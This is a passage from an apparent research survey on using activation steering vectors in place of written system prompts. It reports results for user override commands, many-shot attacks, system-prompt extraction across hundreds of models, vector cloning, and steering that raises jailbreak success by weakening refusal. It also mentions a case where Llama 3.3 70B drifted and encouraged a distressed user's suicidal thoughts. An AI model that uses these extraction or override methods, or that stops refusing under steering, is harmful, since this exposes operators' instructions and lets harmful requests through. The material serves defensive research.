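The attack tests used 20 rules about the form of an answer, such as using emojis, writing only in capital letters or replying only in Spanish. In each test, the user asked the model to follow a rule that the operator wanted it not to follow. The defence was either a system prompt forbidding the behaviour, placed before or after the user's message, or a vector suppressing it. A script checked whether the answer avoided the forbidden form, and language-model judges rated its relevance and fluency. As in AxBench, the harmonic mean of these results gives a score out of 2.

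In the command attack, the user asked for the forbidden form and also told the model to disregard any instruction against it. The table compares this attack with a plain request for the same form. Both vectors act at one layer.

| Defence | 12B, plain request | 12B, command | 27B, plain request | 27B, command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt before the user's message | 0.769 | 0.427 | 0.774 | 0.275 |
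| Prompt after the user's message | 0.815 | 0.171 | 0.815 | 0.135 |
| Vector trained on likelihood | 1.041 | 0.728 | 0.969 | 0.700 |
| Vector trained with RePS | 1.104 | 0.870 | 0.960 | 0.734 |

The vectors already scored higher than the written prompt on plain requests, which explains part of their lead when users tried to override the instruction. The override command also lowered their scores much less. On Gemma-3-12B, the RePS vector lost 21% of its score, while the written prompt lost 44% when it came first and 79% when it came last. On Gemma-3-27B, the losses were 24%, 64% and 83%, respectively. The vector trained on likelihood lost about 30% on both models, so most of the resistance comes from using a vector and only a little from the RePS loss.

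The written prompt did worse on the larger model. The Stanford team attributes this to the larger model's greater ability to follow instructions, including a user's instruction to ignore the operator. If this trend continues, written prompts would need the most protection in the strongest models, unless developers train those models to prioritize the operator's instructions.

The choice of layer made a large difference on smaller models. Under the command attack on Gemma-2-2B, the RePS vector scored 0.808 at layer 10 and 0.557 at layer 20. On Gemma-2-9B, it scored 0.952 at layer 20 and 0.518 at layer 31. At the later layer, the attack reduced the vector's score by almost half compared with plain requests.

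Even the better scores are consistent with many failures. RePS averaged about 0.87 on the 12B model, which is what a defence would score if it gave perfect answers 44% of the time and failed completely otherwise. The vector worked well against other languages, emojis and exclamation marks, but much less well against the passive voice, the past tense and double line breaks. The Stanford team suggests that emojis and foreign languages differ more from the model's usual answers, which gives training a clearer signal.

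A vector can suppress a behaviour without making the model refuse the request for it. In one example, a user wrote in capitals to ask for present-wrapping instructions written only in capital letters. With a vector suppressing capitals, Gemma-3-12B's response promised a guide "using all capital letters" but gave it in ordinary type. An operator might prefer a polite refusal, which they can request in a written prompt.

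The written prompts may also have been weaker than necessary. GPT-4o-mini wrote the suppression prompts, and one of the templates for the 20 rules asked it to keep the model from including "content related to" the rule. That wording suits a topic such as the Golden Gate Bridge better than a rule about capital letters. When the Stanford team tested suppression on AxBench topics, with users who asked for the topic but did not try to override the instruction, the written prompt outscored the RePS vector on every model, including by 1.297 to 1.035 on the 12B model and 1.258 to 1.031 on the 27B model. A better prompt for the format rules might have narrowed the gap, although it could hardly have prevented the command from working.

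In the other attack, which the Stanford team ran on Gemma-3-12B, the user fills the context with up to 200 examples of the forbidden behaviour. The vector did much better than a system prompt placed before the user's text, especially as the number of examples grew. A system prompt placed after the user's text tended to leak. It did about as well as the vector according to the paper's main discussion, but best of all according to an appendix.

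Oddly, the later position was the worst choice against commands and the best against examples. The printed samples of both attacks include an order to disregard later instructions, so that order can't explain the difference. Perhaps the command sits right beside the request and makes clear which instruction it means, whereas a long list of examples relies on quantity and a fresh reminder can interrupt it.

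Because the contexts were long, the software steered only the answer and the 100 tokens before it. The model processed nearly all of the user's examples without steering, yet the vector still resisted them well. This suggests that a vector doesn't have to distort the user's message to resist it.

### Long conversations without an attacker

In *You Can’t Steal Nothing*, Cao and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a varying number of ordinary question-and-answer exchanges before each test question and scored the answer with the same 10-point judge as before. This test doesn't measure resistance to overrides, because the exchanges weren't designed to change the model's behaviour.

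With the written prompt, the score fell as the conversation got longer, dropped sharply after eight rounds, and was close to the minimum of 1 after ten. At 15 rounds, every answer received a 1. The system vector still scored 7.74 at that point, about the same as its score on single questions. Cao and colleagues conclude that the vector prevents the model from forgetting its instructions.

However, a model that had only forgotten its instructions shouldn't score 1. Llama-3-8B scored 3.49 with no prompt, because it still answered the questions sensibly. Cao and colleagues mention that at 15 rounds the model with the written prompt repeated irrelevant content at random, which suggests that it had stopped working.

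The conversation may have outgrown the model. Llama-2 was built for at most 4,096 tokens and tends to produce nonsense beyond that. Cao and colleagues describe the test without giving token counts, but a rough calculation is possible. The five prompts average 482 tokens. If every round takes L tokens, the written prompt and 11 rounds exceed the window when

11L + 482 > 4,096, so L > 329

Rounds of that length are plausible, since Llama-2's chat model often writes several paragraphs. But 15 rounds of 329 tokens come to 4,935, which is too long even without a system prompt, and the vector's score didn't fall. Fifteen rounds fit only if L is at most 273. An overrun can therefore explain both results only if the two conditions differed in conversation length, perhaps because the prompted model wrote longer answers, or in how the software handled the excess text. Repeating the test on a model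 with a much longer window would show whether an overrun was the cause.

Cao and colleagues say they wrote ten new questions for the history, but a test in the fifteenth round needs 14 earlier exchanges. They must have reused some questions or added more, and repeated questions could make a model more likely to repeat itself.

If the vector's advantage in this test is real, it shows that a vector can keep its effect while the context fills up with neutral text, which is useful against the drift that long conversations cause. The result may not apply to a user who argues with the persona in every message, because that text is quite different from neutral text.

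### Holding a model to its default persona

Some users draw a model out of its persona without meaning to. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found in *The Assistant Axis* that models drift from their usual character when the conversation turns to how they work or when the user is emotionally vulnerable. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, which are larger than most of the models used in this field.

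To find the direction of the drift, Lu and colleagues listed 275 roles with the help of Claude Sonnet 4, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, giving 1,200 answers. They filtered these answers and averaged the hidden states for the rest, much as in the persona-vector pipeline. They also averaged the hidden states for answers in the model's default manner. The Assistant Axis is the default average minus the average over all the roles that the model had fully adopted. It points from characters such as ghosts and bards towards consultants and reviewers.

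Steering a model slightly away from the Assistant end made it more willing to become somebody else, and stronger steering often gave it a mystical, theatrical style. To keep a model in its default character, Lu and colleagues used a conditional method that they call activation capping. It measures where the hidden state lies along the axis and intervenes only when the state leaves its normal range. A lower limit τ, for example, would work like this, with u as the axis scaled to length 1:

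h' = h + ReLU(τ − h·u) u

If τ is 3 and the state is at 4, the formula changes nothing. If a conversation has pushed the state down to 1, the formula adds 2u to bring it back to 3. The RePS removal step sets an upper limit instead, keeping the state from going above zero along an unwanted direction. Both corrections grow as the conversation pushes the state further past the limit, which constant steering can't do.

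In one simulated conversation with a user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B moved steadily away from the Assistant end and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. Capping reduced this behaviour. Lu and colleagues report that capping generally reduced the rate of harmful or bizarre answers without reducing the models' capabilities, and made the models more resistant to jailbreaks that assign them a new persona.

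This is encouraging evidence that controlling hidden states can keep a model in character under pressure, but the developers had already trained that character into the model. An operator's persona may lie in the opposite direction. In Qwen 3 32B, "pirate" is among the five roles least similar to the default Assistant, so a cap on this axis would work against an operator who wanted the model to play a pirate.

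A cap on one axis also leaves much of a character unconstrained. The default Assistant sits almost at the edge of the range along the main direction that separates the roles, but well inside the range along the next nine, so many different characters are about equally assistant-like. An operator who wanted to protect a particular persona could build an axis from that persona's own answers and measure its normal range in ordinary conversations, but would probably need to limit several directions.

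### Why a persona may be harder to defend than a prohibition

None of these experiments sets the same persona in the same model by written prompt and by vector, then tests both versions against users who try to override it. Bigelow and colleagues come closest, using trait vectors and opposing examples but no written prompt. The RePS tests use both written prompts and vectors, but to impose a prohibition rather than a persona.

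That difference probably favours the vector. A model that suppresses emojis or capital letters only has to leave them out, which it would normally do anyway. A model playing a pirate has to keep doing something unusual in every sentence, and a user who tells it to drop the act is asking for behaviour its training already encourages.

The belief equation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the log odds of an unusual behaviour start at −3 and a vector can shift them by 6 in either direction. Prohibiting the behaviour takes them to −9, while inducing a persona that has it takes them only to 3. With the invented values from before, a user would need 81 examples to break the prohibition but only 9 to break the persona.

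How strongly a model shows a trait before steering varies a great deal between traits. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, built vectors for 53 traits on Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Both models already showed all nine traits of a good working agent, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, and steering hardly changed them. Steering had the largest effect on traits that conflict with the models' default manner, including hyperbole and sycophancy. An operator who wants a calm, competent helper may therefore have little steered behavior for users to override, while an operator who wants a braggart depends heavily on the vector. The study scored answers to ordinary questions, so it measured how much steering can change each trait but not how well the change holds when a user objects.

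A direct test would first need a prompt and a vector that work equally well when users aren't trying to override them, since the RePS vectors enforced format rules better than prompts even before any attack. The test could then try to override both with polite requests, commands and long lists of examples, and count how often the model kept the persona and still answered the question with each method.

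Such a test should also include requests that the operator would want the assistant to obey. For example, a user who can't follow a pirate persona's instructions for treating a burn may ask for plain English, which matters more than staying in character. A written prompt can state that exception in one sentence. A constant vector would keep pushing the model towards pirate speech unless its training had covered such cases, and making it more resistant to users who try to break the persona may also make it more resistant to this request.

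## Keeping the instruction secret

Written system prompts still leak often in late 2026, which is one reason to move them out of the context. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) tested 363 models on OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies. Each system prompt contained a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it. An AI agent, working with a human researcher, then tried to make the model print the code. It succeeded with 296 models and failed with 50. The other 17 were unusable, some because they produce only audio.

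Ready-made requests of one or two messages got 234 of the 296 models to reveal the code. These include Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.5, as well as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two of the models that researchers use most in work on activation vectors. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are among the models that did not reveal it.

The test shows only whether these attempts got the model to reveal the code in at least one conversation, so other attempts might work where these failed. Models might also be less likely to reveal a password or a medical record than a meaningless code. But the result fits an earlier finding by Ogundoyin and colleagues (2025), cited by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, that 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs were vulnerable to prompt extraction.

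An attacker can extract a system prompt by sending the model messages, without breaking into a server. A useful model has to be able to quote and summarise its context, which includes the system prompt, so the attacker looks for a message that makes the model treat the prompt like any other text. Developers can train models to refuse such messages, but *You Can't Steal Nothing* argues that this training covers only the patterns developers foresee. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) had already reported extracting secret system messages from Claude and Bing Chat, and concluded that neither output filters nor instructions to keep the prompt private were enough.

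Newer defences monitor the whole conversation. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that looks for a series of related attempts to extract the prompt and then blocks the session. In tests against two automated attacks on four open models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, the attacks reproduced the prompt exactly in at most 1% of cases, and the full prompt appeared within a longer output in at most 9%. The detector wrongly flagged up to 3.4% of ordinary queries, and it can't link attempts that an attacker makes from several accounts. But it needs no access to the model's internals, so an operator who rents a model could use it.

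Security guidance tells developers to assume that prompts will leak. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, from the software security project OWASP, says that a system prompt is neither a secret nor a security control. It advises developers to store passwords elsewhere and use ordinary software to check what each user is allowed to do. In one of its examples, a bank's system prompt gives a daily transaction limit of $5,000. Hiding that figure doesn't solve the problem if the model alone enforces the limit.

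A vector doesn't change this advice. A password that never appears in the training answers can't get into a system vector, so the model couldn't use it. A vector might, however, protect the operator's work on the prompt's wording and rules.

### How much a system vector leaks

Cao and colleagues tried ten attacks on the written prompts and the system vectors. GPT-4o then rated how similar the text from each attack was to the real prompt, on a scale of 1 to 10. Cao and colleagues avoided comparing the texts character by character because a vector doesn't store the exact word order, so that comparison would have unfairly favoured the vectors. The table's averages cover all ten attacks, and "worst" is the highest score any attack reached against that defence.

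| Model | Written prompt, average | System vector, average | Written prompt, worst | System vector, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.1 | 2.7 | 6.14 | 3.44 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.7 | 2.9 | 8.43 | 3.56 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.1 | 2.6 | 7.44 | 3.73 |

On Llama-3-8B, the same attack was the most effective against both the text prompt and the vector, but replacing the text with the vector cut the attack's score from 8.43 to 3.56. Defences that kept the text lowered the score much less, to between 7.61 and 7.89, whether they added a reminder not to disclose the prompt, an example of an attack, or marks around the user's message.

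Repeating an attack also helped much less against the vector than against a written prompt. One automated attack sends several versions of a query and keeps the longest passage that the answers share. On Llama-3-8B with a written prompt, repetition raised the score from 3.57 to 7.53 because the real text came back each time. With the vector, the score stayed at about 2. Cao and colleagues found that the answers had similar meanings but different wording, so they shared no long passage.

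The vector also resisted extraction when the attacker could dictate the first words of the answer, which makes a refusal less likely. In that test, its scores on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B were at most 2.30, while the undefended written prompts scored between 4.52 and 7.51.

A leakage score of about 3 is hard to interpret because Cao and colleagues report no score for a model without any prompt. The score may not fall to 1 even when the model has no text to reveal. A model that behaves like Paimon, the video-game companion, will probably mention Paimon in any prompt it invents, and the judge would presumably raise the score for that. *PromptKeeper* (2024) points out that even the answer to a harmless question about what an assistant can do may reveal its role and restrictions.

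The comparison with LoRA suggests that the vector is close to this unknown minimum. On Llama-3-8B, a LoRA trained for as long as SysVec had an average leakage score of 2.90, against 2.94 for the vector. That LoRA recovered only a quarter of the written prompt's benefit. Longer training raised that share to 61% but raised the leakage score only to 2.98. If the score mostly reflected what the model had learned about the prompt, it should have risen further.

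Most of the protection therefore seems to come from removing the text, whatever replaces it. Soft prompts leaked slightly more, at 3.21 and 3.73, possibly because they still occupy positions in the context that the model can attend to. Hiding an instruction is of little use if the model no longer follows it, so the case for a vector over a LoRA depends on how well each preserves the assistant's behaviour. SysVec preserved it almost perfectly for Cao and colleagues but poorly in Yang and colleagues' test with 50 prompts.

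### Copying the behaviour without the text

Cao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how SysVec works. This attacker has a copy of the same model, knows which layer the vector acts on, and can see the probabilities that the service assigns to each possible next token. The attacker adds a new vector to the local copy and trains it until the two sets of probabilities match. The measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, usually written as

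KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(w) log(P(w) / Q(w))

where P(w) is the service's probability for token w and Q(w) is the local copy's. Suppose the service gives "Ahoy" a probability of 0.8 and "Hello" 0.2, while the copy gives each 0.5. The divergence is 0.8 log 1.6 + 0.2 log 0.4, or about 0.19. It falls to zero when the copy also gives 0.8 and 0.2.

The experiment used Llama-2-7B, the Paimon prompt and 5,000 queries. The scores measure how well the model followed the original prompt, on the same 10-point scale as the earlier utility tests.

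| Instruction | Utility |
|---|---|
| Original written prompt | 7.76 |
| Original system vector | 7.80 |
| Attacker's copied vector | 6.89 |
| Text recovered from the copied vector | 3.35 |

The attacker reproduced most of the behaviour but recovered almost none of the wording. Cao and colleagues don't report a score for this prompt without an instruction. If it was close to the 3.49 they measured on Llama-3-8B, the copied vector reproduced about four fifths of the benefit and the recovered text was useless.

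The low score for the text is only weak evidence that the vector keeps the prompt secret, because Cao and colleagues used an existing method for turning model outputs into prompts, and its maximum length was much shorter than the prompts they wanted to recover. They acknowledge that an attacker with a better method might get usable text.

An attacker who cannot see the model's probabilities might also succeed. Someone with the same open model could collect answers from the service, generate answers without the hidden instruction on their own copy, and train a vector on the pairs as SysVec does. Cao and colleagues did not test this, but they accept that copying a model's behaviour can in theory get around any defence, as long as the model follows its instructions well. A written prompt has the same weakness. Hiding the text gives an operator limited protection against rivals cloning the product.

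Ordinary answers can also reveal individual facts. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) gave eight commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, a secret number to protect, asked them harmless, unrelated questions, and tried to infer the number from their answers. The research also led to an attack that extracted full Social Security numbers from an agent modelled on a commercial product. Those secrets were text in the context, but a vector is also meant to change ordinary answers, so replacing the text with a vector doesn't rule out this kind of inference.

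### A substitute prompt in the context

The operator can also replace the original system prompt with a substitute that keeps the assistant working, as in *ProxyPrompt* (Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues, 2026). The substitute stays in the context, but it is meant to prevent an attacker who extracts it from reproducing the task or learning the sensitive parts of the original.

ProxyPrompt protected 250 of 264 combinations of model and prompt (94.70%), while the next-best defence protected 113 (42.80%). These results are based on counts of protected prompts, so they aren't directly comparable with SysVec's average similarity scores. Showing which method is safer would require testing both on the same prompts.

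A user who extracts the context from a model with a system vector finds no instruction in it. ProxyPrompt keeps an instruction in the context, so its security depends on that instruction being useless outside the application and on the real instruction staying hidden from the user. Because the model still reads the instruction through attention, ProxyPrompt doesn't have to fit a long list of rules into one fixed shift, but the instruction still takes up space in the context.

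### Turning a vector back into text

A vector is as unreadable to everyone else as it is to an attacker. An auditor who opens the file for a Llama-3-8B system vector sees 4,096 numbers and can't tell whether they make the assistant cheerful or make it recommend a sponsor's products. An operator who has lost the original prompt can't tell either.

One way to make a vector more readable is to search for text with a similar effect. Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, do this for persona vectors on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. They start with 100 candidate prompts of eight tokens each and repeatedly replace tokens, using gradients to pick promising replacements. The score for a prompt t is

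f(t) = − e(t)·v / ‖e(t)‖

where e(t) is the hidden state of the prompt's last token and v is the persona vector. The minus sign means that a high score goes to a prompt pointing away from the persona, because the goal was to suppress traits such as sycophancy. A second term in the full objective penalises token sequences that the model finds improbable, to keep the results closer to normal language.

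The best prompts for sycophancy gave a rate of 49.90%, compared with 79.24%. A vector can therefore guide the search for text that changes behaviour. But the strongest prompts were often fragments, mixtures of several languages or nonsense. Saini and colleagues got more natural prompts when they began with a relevant phrase such as "Please answer honestly", but an auditor who doesn't know what a vector does wouldn't know which phrase to start from.

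Even a readable prompt might be a poor translation of the vector. Suppose we reverse the sign of the score to look for prompts that point towards the earlier pirate persona, with v = (3, −1, 0). Two prompts with last-token states of (3, 0, 1) and (3, 0, −1) both score 9/√10, or about 2.8, because the third number in v is 0. The score can't show which prompt is right if their states differ only in that number. Nobody in this work tried to recover a whole system prompt, which would require fitting many rules into the text at once.

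Patch vectors may be easier to inspect, since their weights show which of the prompt's words contributed most. Ardoin and colleagues also found that the finished vector stays closest to the states of those same words, so someone with the original prompt can see what the compression kept. Without the prompt, an inspector could compare the vector with the states of likely words. This might identify "capital" or "industry" without showing whether the instruction said to mention the subject or avoid it.

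### Can the model tell that a vector is steering it?

If a model could report the vectors acting on it, users could discover them by asking. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) tested this in *Steering Awareness* on seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They added a vector for a concept such as London to the hidden state of the last prompt token, about two thirds of the way through the model's layers, then asked the model whether anything had been injected and what it was.

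Before fine-tuning, the models reported the injection in 0% to 8.1% of cases. Fonseca Rivera and Africa then fine-tuned each model on 500 concepts and tested it on 121 new ones. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the injections and named the right concept in 71.2% of cases. Llama 3 8B detected only 43.3% and DeepSeek 7B only 50.0%. None of the seven models reported an injection when there was none.

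Whether a model can detect a vector should depend on the vector's strength and on how unusual its direction is. Fonseca Rivera and Africa express this as a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

Σ describes how much the numbers in ordinary hidden states vary, separately and together. If they vary independently, the formula divides each number in v by its usual spread before taking the length. With a spread of 1 for every number, the pirate vector has a ratio of √10, or about 3.2, at α = 1. If the first number normally has a spread of 6, the ratio falls to about 1.1, because a shift of 3 is only half the usual spread. In the tests on Gemma 2 9B, detection was close to zero below a strength of 1 and above 90% at 2.

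The fine-tuned detectors recognised only vectors similar to those in their training. Gemma 2 9B detected 96% of vectors from two other methods of comparing averages, which gave nearly the same directions as the training vectors. It detected only 1% of vectors from principal component analysis, whose directions had little in common with the training vectors, even when the lengths were equal. SysVec's trained vectors may point in different directions again, so such a detector could easily miss them. The experiments also used vectors for single concepts, added at one token, rather than vectors for whole system prompts, added at every token.

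Detecting steering did not protect the models from it. In five models, vectors meant to produce wrong answers succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often after the detection training. The training also reduced Gemma's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 82.8% to 13.0%, although slightly weakening the fine-tuning raised it to 33.2% without reducing detection.

These results are mostly reassuring for an operator who wants secrecy, because users learn almost nothing by asking an ordinary model, "Is a hidden vector changing your replies?" This also means users can't rely on the model to disclose the steering. An auditor might learn more by loading an unknown vector into a separate, specially trained copy of the model and asking that copy what the vector contains. This could work for a simple trait if the vector resembles those the copy was trained on. But if a system vector encodes twenty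 rules, correctly identifying one concept would leave most of the instruction unknown.

### Confidentiality and disclosure

Operators can have good reasons to keep instructions private. Writing a good prompt takes testing and knowledge of the subject, and a competitor who extracts it can use it without doing that work. OWASP describes attackers who read a prompt's restrictions and then design messages to get around them. Users may also want secrecy, as in a mystery game where the assistant knows who the murderer is.

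Users also have an interest in what the instructions say. Someone who asks a shopping assistant to compare two phones would want to know if the operator had told it to favour one. Outsiders can sometimes check because written prompts leak. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues mention public collections with prompts from more than 30 AI products, and the study of 407 prompts that opened the discussion of system prompts relied on such leaks. If operators moved to vectors, this kind of evidence would largely disappear. Ardoin and colleagues themselves warn that unreadable instruction vectors could hide a prompt's intent from human reviewers.

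Researchers can learn some of what a leaked prompt would reveal by using the application and observing its responses. OWASP expects that attackers can work out many of a prompt's restrictions this way. The method works best for tone, format and common refusals. An instruction that applies only when somebody mentions a particular competitor might never come up in testing, and if it is stored as a vector, reviewers have no text to find it in.

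A developer can hide an instruction's wording from users and still let others read it. Cao and colleagues suggest that developers who rent a model could send their written prompt to its owner, who would train and apply the vector for them. The owner could then read the instruction, check it against its rules, and keep it for auditors.

An auditor would still need evidence that the vector came from that text, since a dishonest operator could submit a harmless prompt and deploy a vector trained on something else. The auditor could train a second vector from the text, but SysVec starts training from a random vector, so the two results may not match. The auditor would then have to compare the model's behavior with each vector, with the same risk of missing a rare rule. Repeating the original training exactly would be a stronger check, but the operator would have to keep the training answers,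 the settings and the random starting vector along with the prompt.

Users could get less detail than auditors. An operator could publish a short description of the assistant's role, the subjects it avoids and any commercial interests built into it. Users can already discover most of the role by talking to the assistant, so the description would give away little. It would also tell them about the commercial interests, which they are much less likely to discover through conversation.

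## Side effects on refusals and coherence

Replacing a written instruction, such as a request for JSON or a cheerful tone, with an activation vector can make the model more willing to help with harmful requests, even when the operator wants to change only the form of its answers. Strong steering can also make the answers incoherent.

### How a vector affects behaviour outside its purpose

Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that one direction in a chat model's hidden states largely controls whether it refuses a request. Adding this direction makes the model refuse, and removing it makes the model comply. Suppose a model refuses whenever a weighted sum of its hidden state, w·h, is above 3. Steering with a vector v at strength α adds α(w·v) to this sum, as in the belief equation from Bigelow and colleagues.

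Let w = (−0.5, 0, 1), and let a harmful request put the state at (1, 2, 4). The weighted sum is 3.5, so the model refuses. The earlier pirate vector, v = (3, −1, 0), has w·v = −1.5, so adding it once lowers the sum to 2 and the model answers, although pirate speech has nothing to do with the request. In this simple model, a vector does not affect refusals only if it is perpendicular to w.

Constant steering shifts the activations at every token equally, so a vector can also affect tokens where the written prompt would have done little. These include the first few words of an answer, which usually determine whether the model refuses or helps.

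Varying the strength doesn't necessarily solve this. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, tested a JSON vector whose strength c depends on the token:

c = z̄ − h·u

Here u is the JSON direction, scaled to length 1, and z̄ is the average position along u at the last token of requests that include a written JSON instruction. If z̄ is 5 and a token is at 1, the software adds 4u. It shifts any token below z̄, even one that the written instruction would not have shifted.

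### Vectors for compliance and JSON

Xiong and colleagues studied what happens when a developer steers a model for a harmless purpose and an outsider then sends it harmful requests. They used Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. They built one vector, meant to stop the models from refusing innocent requests, from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with a refusal and a helpful reply. They built a second vector, for JSON output, from 400 requests with and without the format instruction.

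On Gemma-7B, the compliance vector cut refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON from 69% to 81%. On Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, refusals of harmless requests fell by only 2 or 3 percentage points, while valid JSON rose by 13 and 6 points, respectively.

Xiong and colleagues measured the side effects by sending the models the 400 harmful requests of the HarmBench benchmark, without disguising them. Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 2% of the requests before steering and 38.5% with the compliance vector. This increase is not very surprising, because that vector was made to suppress refusals. On Llama-2-7B, the JSON vector raised the rate from 0% to 11.5%. That result is more worrying for anyone who wants to replace a prompt, because a file format has no obvious connection with refusing.

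Steering also helped attackers who use software to reword a request until the model answers it. One such attack succeeded 77% of the time on unsteered Llama-2-7B, 95% with the compliance vector and 88.75% with the JSON vector. Two other attacks showed the same pattern, but on only 50 requests. In one of them, the JSON vector raised the success rate from 10% to 14%, which is two more answers.

Xiong and colleagues trace the damage to the start of the answer. When they compared the steered and unsteered models' next-word probabilities, the differences were largest for the first few tokens and then quickly levelled off. A model that opens with a curly bracket instead of "Sorry" has not begun the way it usually begins a refusal, and each later word depends on the ones before it. They also plotted the hidden states in two dimensions, where the JSON vector moved 58.2% of the harmful requests to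 the harmless side of a dividing line. This is weaker evidence because the plotting method, t-SNE, distorts distances.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, audited more behaviours and larger models. They built difference-of-means vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, and tested them on Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and four Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. They gave the models 100 harmful requests, either plain or wrapped in one of two simple attack templates.

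Some vectors raised the success rate of attacks by up to 57 percentage points, and others lowered it by up to 50. In one example, Qwen2.5-14B answered 4% of harmful requests without steering, 42% when steered towards self-awareness, and 80% when Li and colleagues also added an attack. The 38-point rise from steering alone was unusual, as the change without an attack was typically below 15 points.

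The trait's name was a poor guide to its effect. A vector against LGBTQ rights made the models harder to attack, but it also made the Qwen models refuse many harmless requests. What did predict the effect was the cosine between the vector and the refusal direction. Li and colleagues fitted a line for each model:

change in attack success per unit of α = γ₀ + γ₁ cos(v, r)

where r is the refusal direction. With the template that dictates how the answer begins, the cosine explained at least 85% of the variation on every model except Qwen2.5-3B, where it explained almost nothing. The slope γ₁ was −125 on Qwen2.5-7B, −181 on the 14B model and −193 on the 32B model. On the largest model, a vector with a cosine of −0.1 would therefore add about 19 points per unit of α compared with a vector at a right angle to r. Size isn't the only influence, since γ₁ was only −37 on Llama-2-7B.

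Li and colleagues then subtracted the overlap from each vector before using it:

v' = v − (v·r) r

The table gives the average change in attack success, in points and in either direction, before and after this correction.

| Model | Plain request | Dictated opening | Refusal phrases forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.7 → 3.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 3.3 → 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.9 → 2.4 | 13.5 → 11.2 | 8.2 → 6.2 |
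| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.3 → 2.5 | 20.6 → 17.4 | 15.6 → 12.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.2 → 1.8 | 12.7 → 10.2 | 17.9 → 14.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.5 → 1.2 | 2.8 → 2.1 | 4.9 → 3.7 |
| Gemma-7B | 4.2 → 3.5 | 5.6 → 4.7 | 4.3 → 3.8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to steering, but their figures support this only when the models are under attack. Even then, the 14B model changed more than the 32B model with the first template. For plain requests, the largest Qwen model changed least.

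The correction typically removed only 15% to 25% of the effect, which seems odd given how well the cosine with r predicts the effect. Vectors that overlap with r may also overlap with other directions involved in refusing, which would make r a marker for all of them. Li and colleagues add that later layers may rebuild what the correction removed.

### A better direction to remove

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, use an optimiser to search for a direction whose removal restores refusals of harmful requests, within limits on how much the steered behaviour may change and how many harmless requests the model may newly refuse. The table gives attack success rates (%), averaged over three behaviours and seven kinds of request.

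| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original vector | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

Removing one learned direction brought attack success below the unsteered level on both Qwen models and close to it on Llama. The vectors kept between 88% (Qwen2.5-14B) and 113% (Llama-3.1-8B) of their intended effect. The method also worked against three kinds of attack that weren't used in the optimisation.

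This suggests that the standard refusal direction was the wrong one to remove. Refusal probably involves several directions, and *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that even five don't capture all of it outside safety contexts. But the correction only has to remove the part of refusal that a given vector disturbs.

Without the limits on the optimiser, false refusals on Llama-3.1-8B rose by 50 points for one behaviour. The method also needs its own training run, so an operator who chose a difference-of-means vector to avoid training would lose that advantage.

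### What the audits don't compare

In their main results, both audits compare the steered model with the same model without steering. Neither gives the model a written prompt for the same behaviour and sends it the same harmful requests. An operator who already uses a prompt needs a different figure:

extra risk = harmful answers with the vector − harmful answers with the prompt

A system prompt that insists on JSON might also make refusals less common. If it raised Llama-2-7B's compliance rate from 0% to 8% (an invented figure), replacing it with the vector would add 3.5 points, rather than the 11.5 it would add if the prompt had no effect.

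*Persona Non Grata* (2026) compares system prompts with activation vectors as ways to set a persona. On Llama-3.1-8B, prompting for a conscientious and agreeable persona left the attack success rate near the model's normal level, but using a vector for the same persona raised it to 81.8%, the highest rate of any persona on that model. The same reversal appeared on a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. *Persona Non Grata* rightly calls this an existence proof that a safe prompt can become a dangerous vector. One persona can't show how often that happens, though, and results for persona vectors may not carry over to a system vector trained on a whole prompt.

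### The cost in coherence

*Steering at the Source* measured coherence on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for six personas, including evil, humorous and helpless ones. Coherence fell in both directions as the steering got stronger, but it collapsed sooner and faster when the vector pushed the model towards an extreme persona than towards neutral answers. Because of this trade-off, Heyman and Vandeputte compared trait scores only at equal coherence.

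Scores on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test, changed by at most 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths at which the written answers were incoherent. SysVec's nearly unchanged MMLU accuracy is therefore poor evidence that its longer answers are sound.

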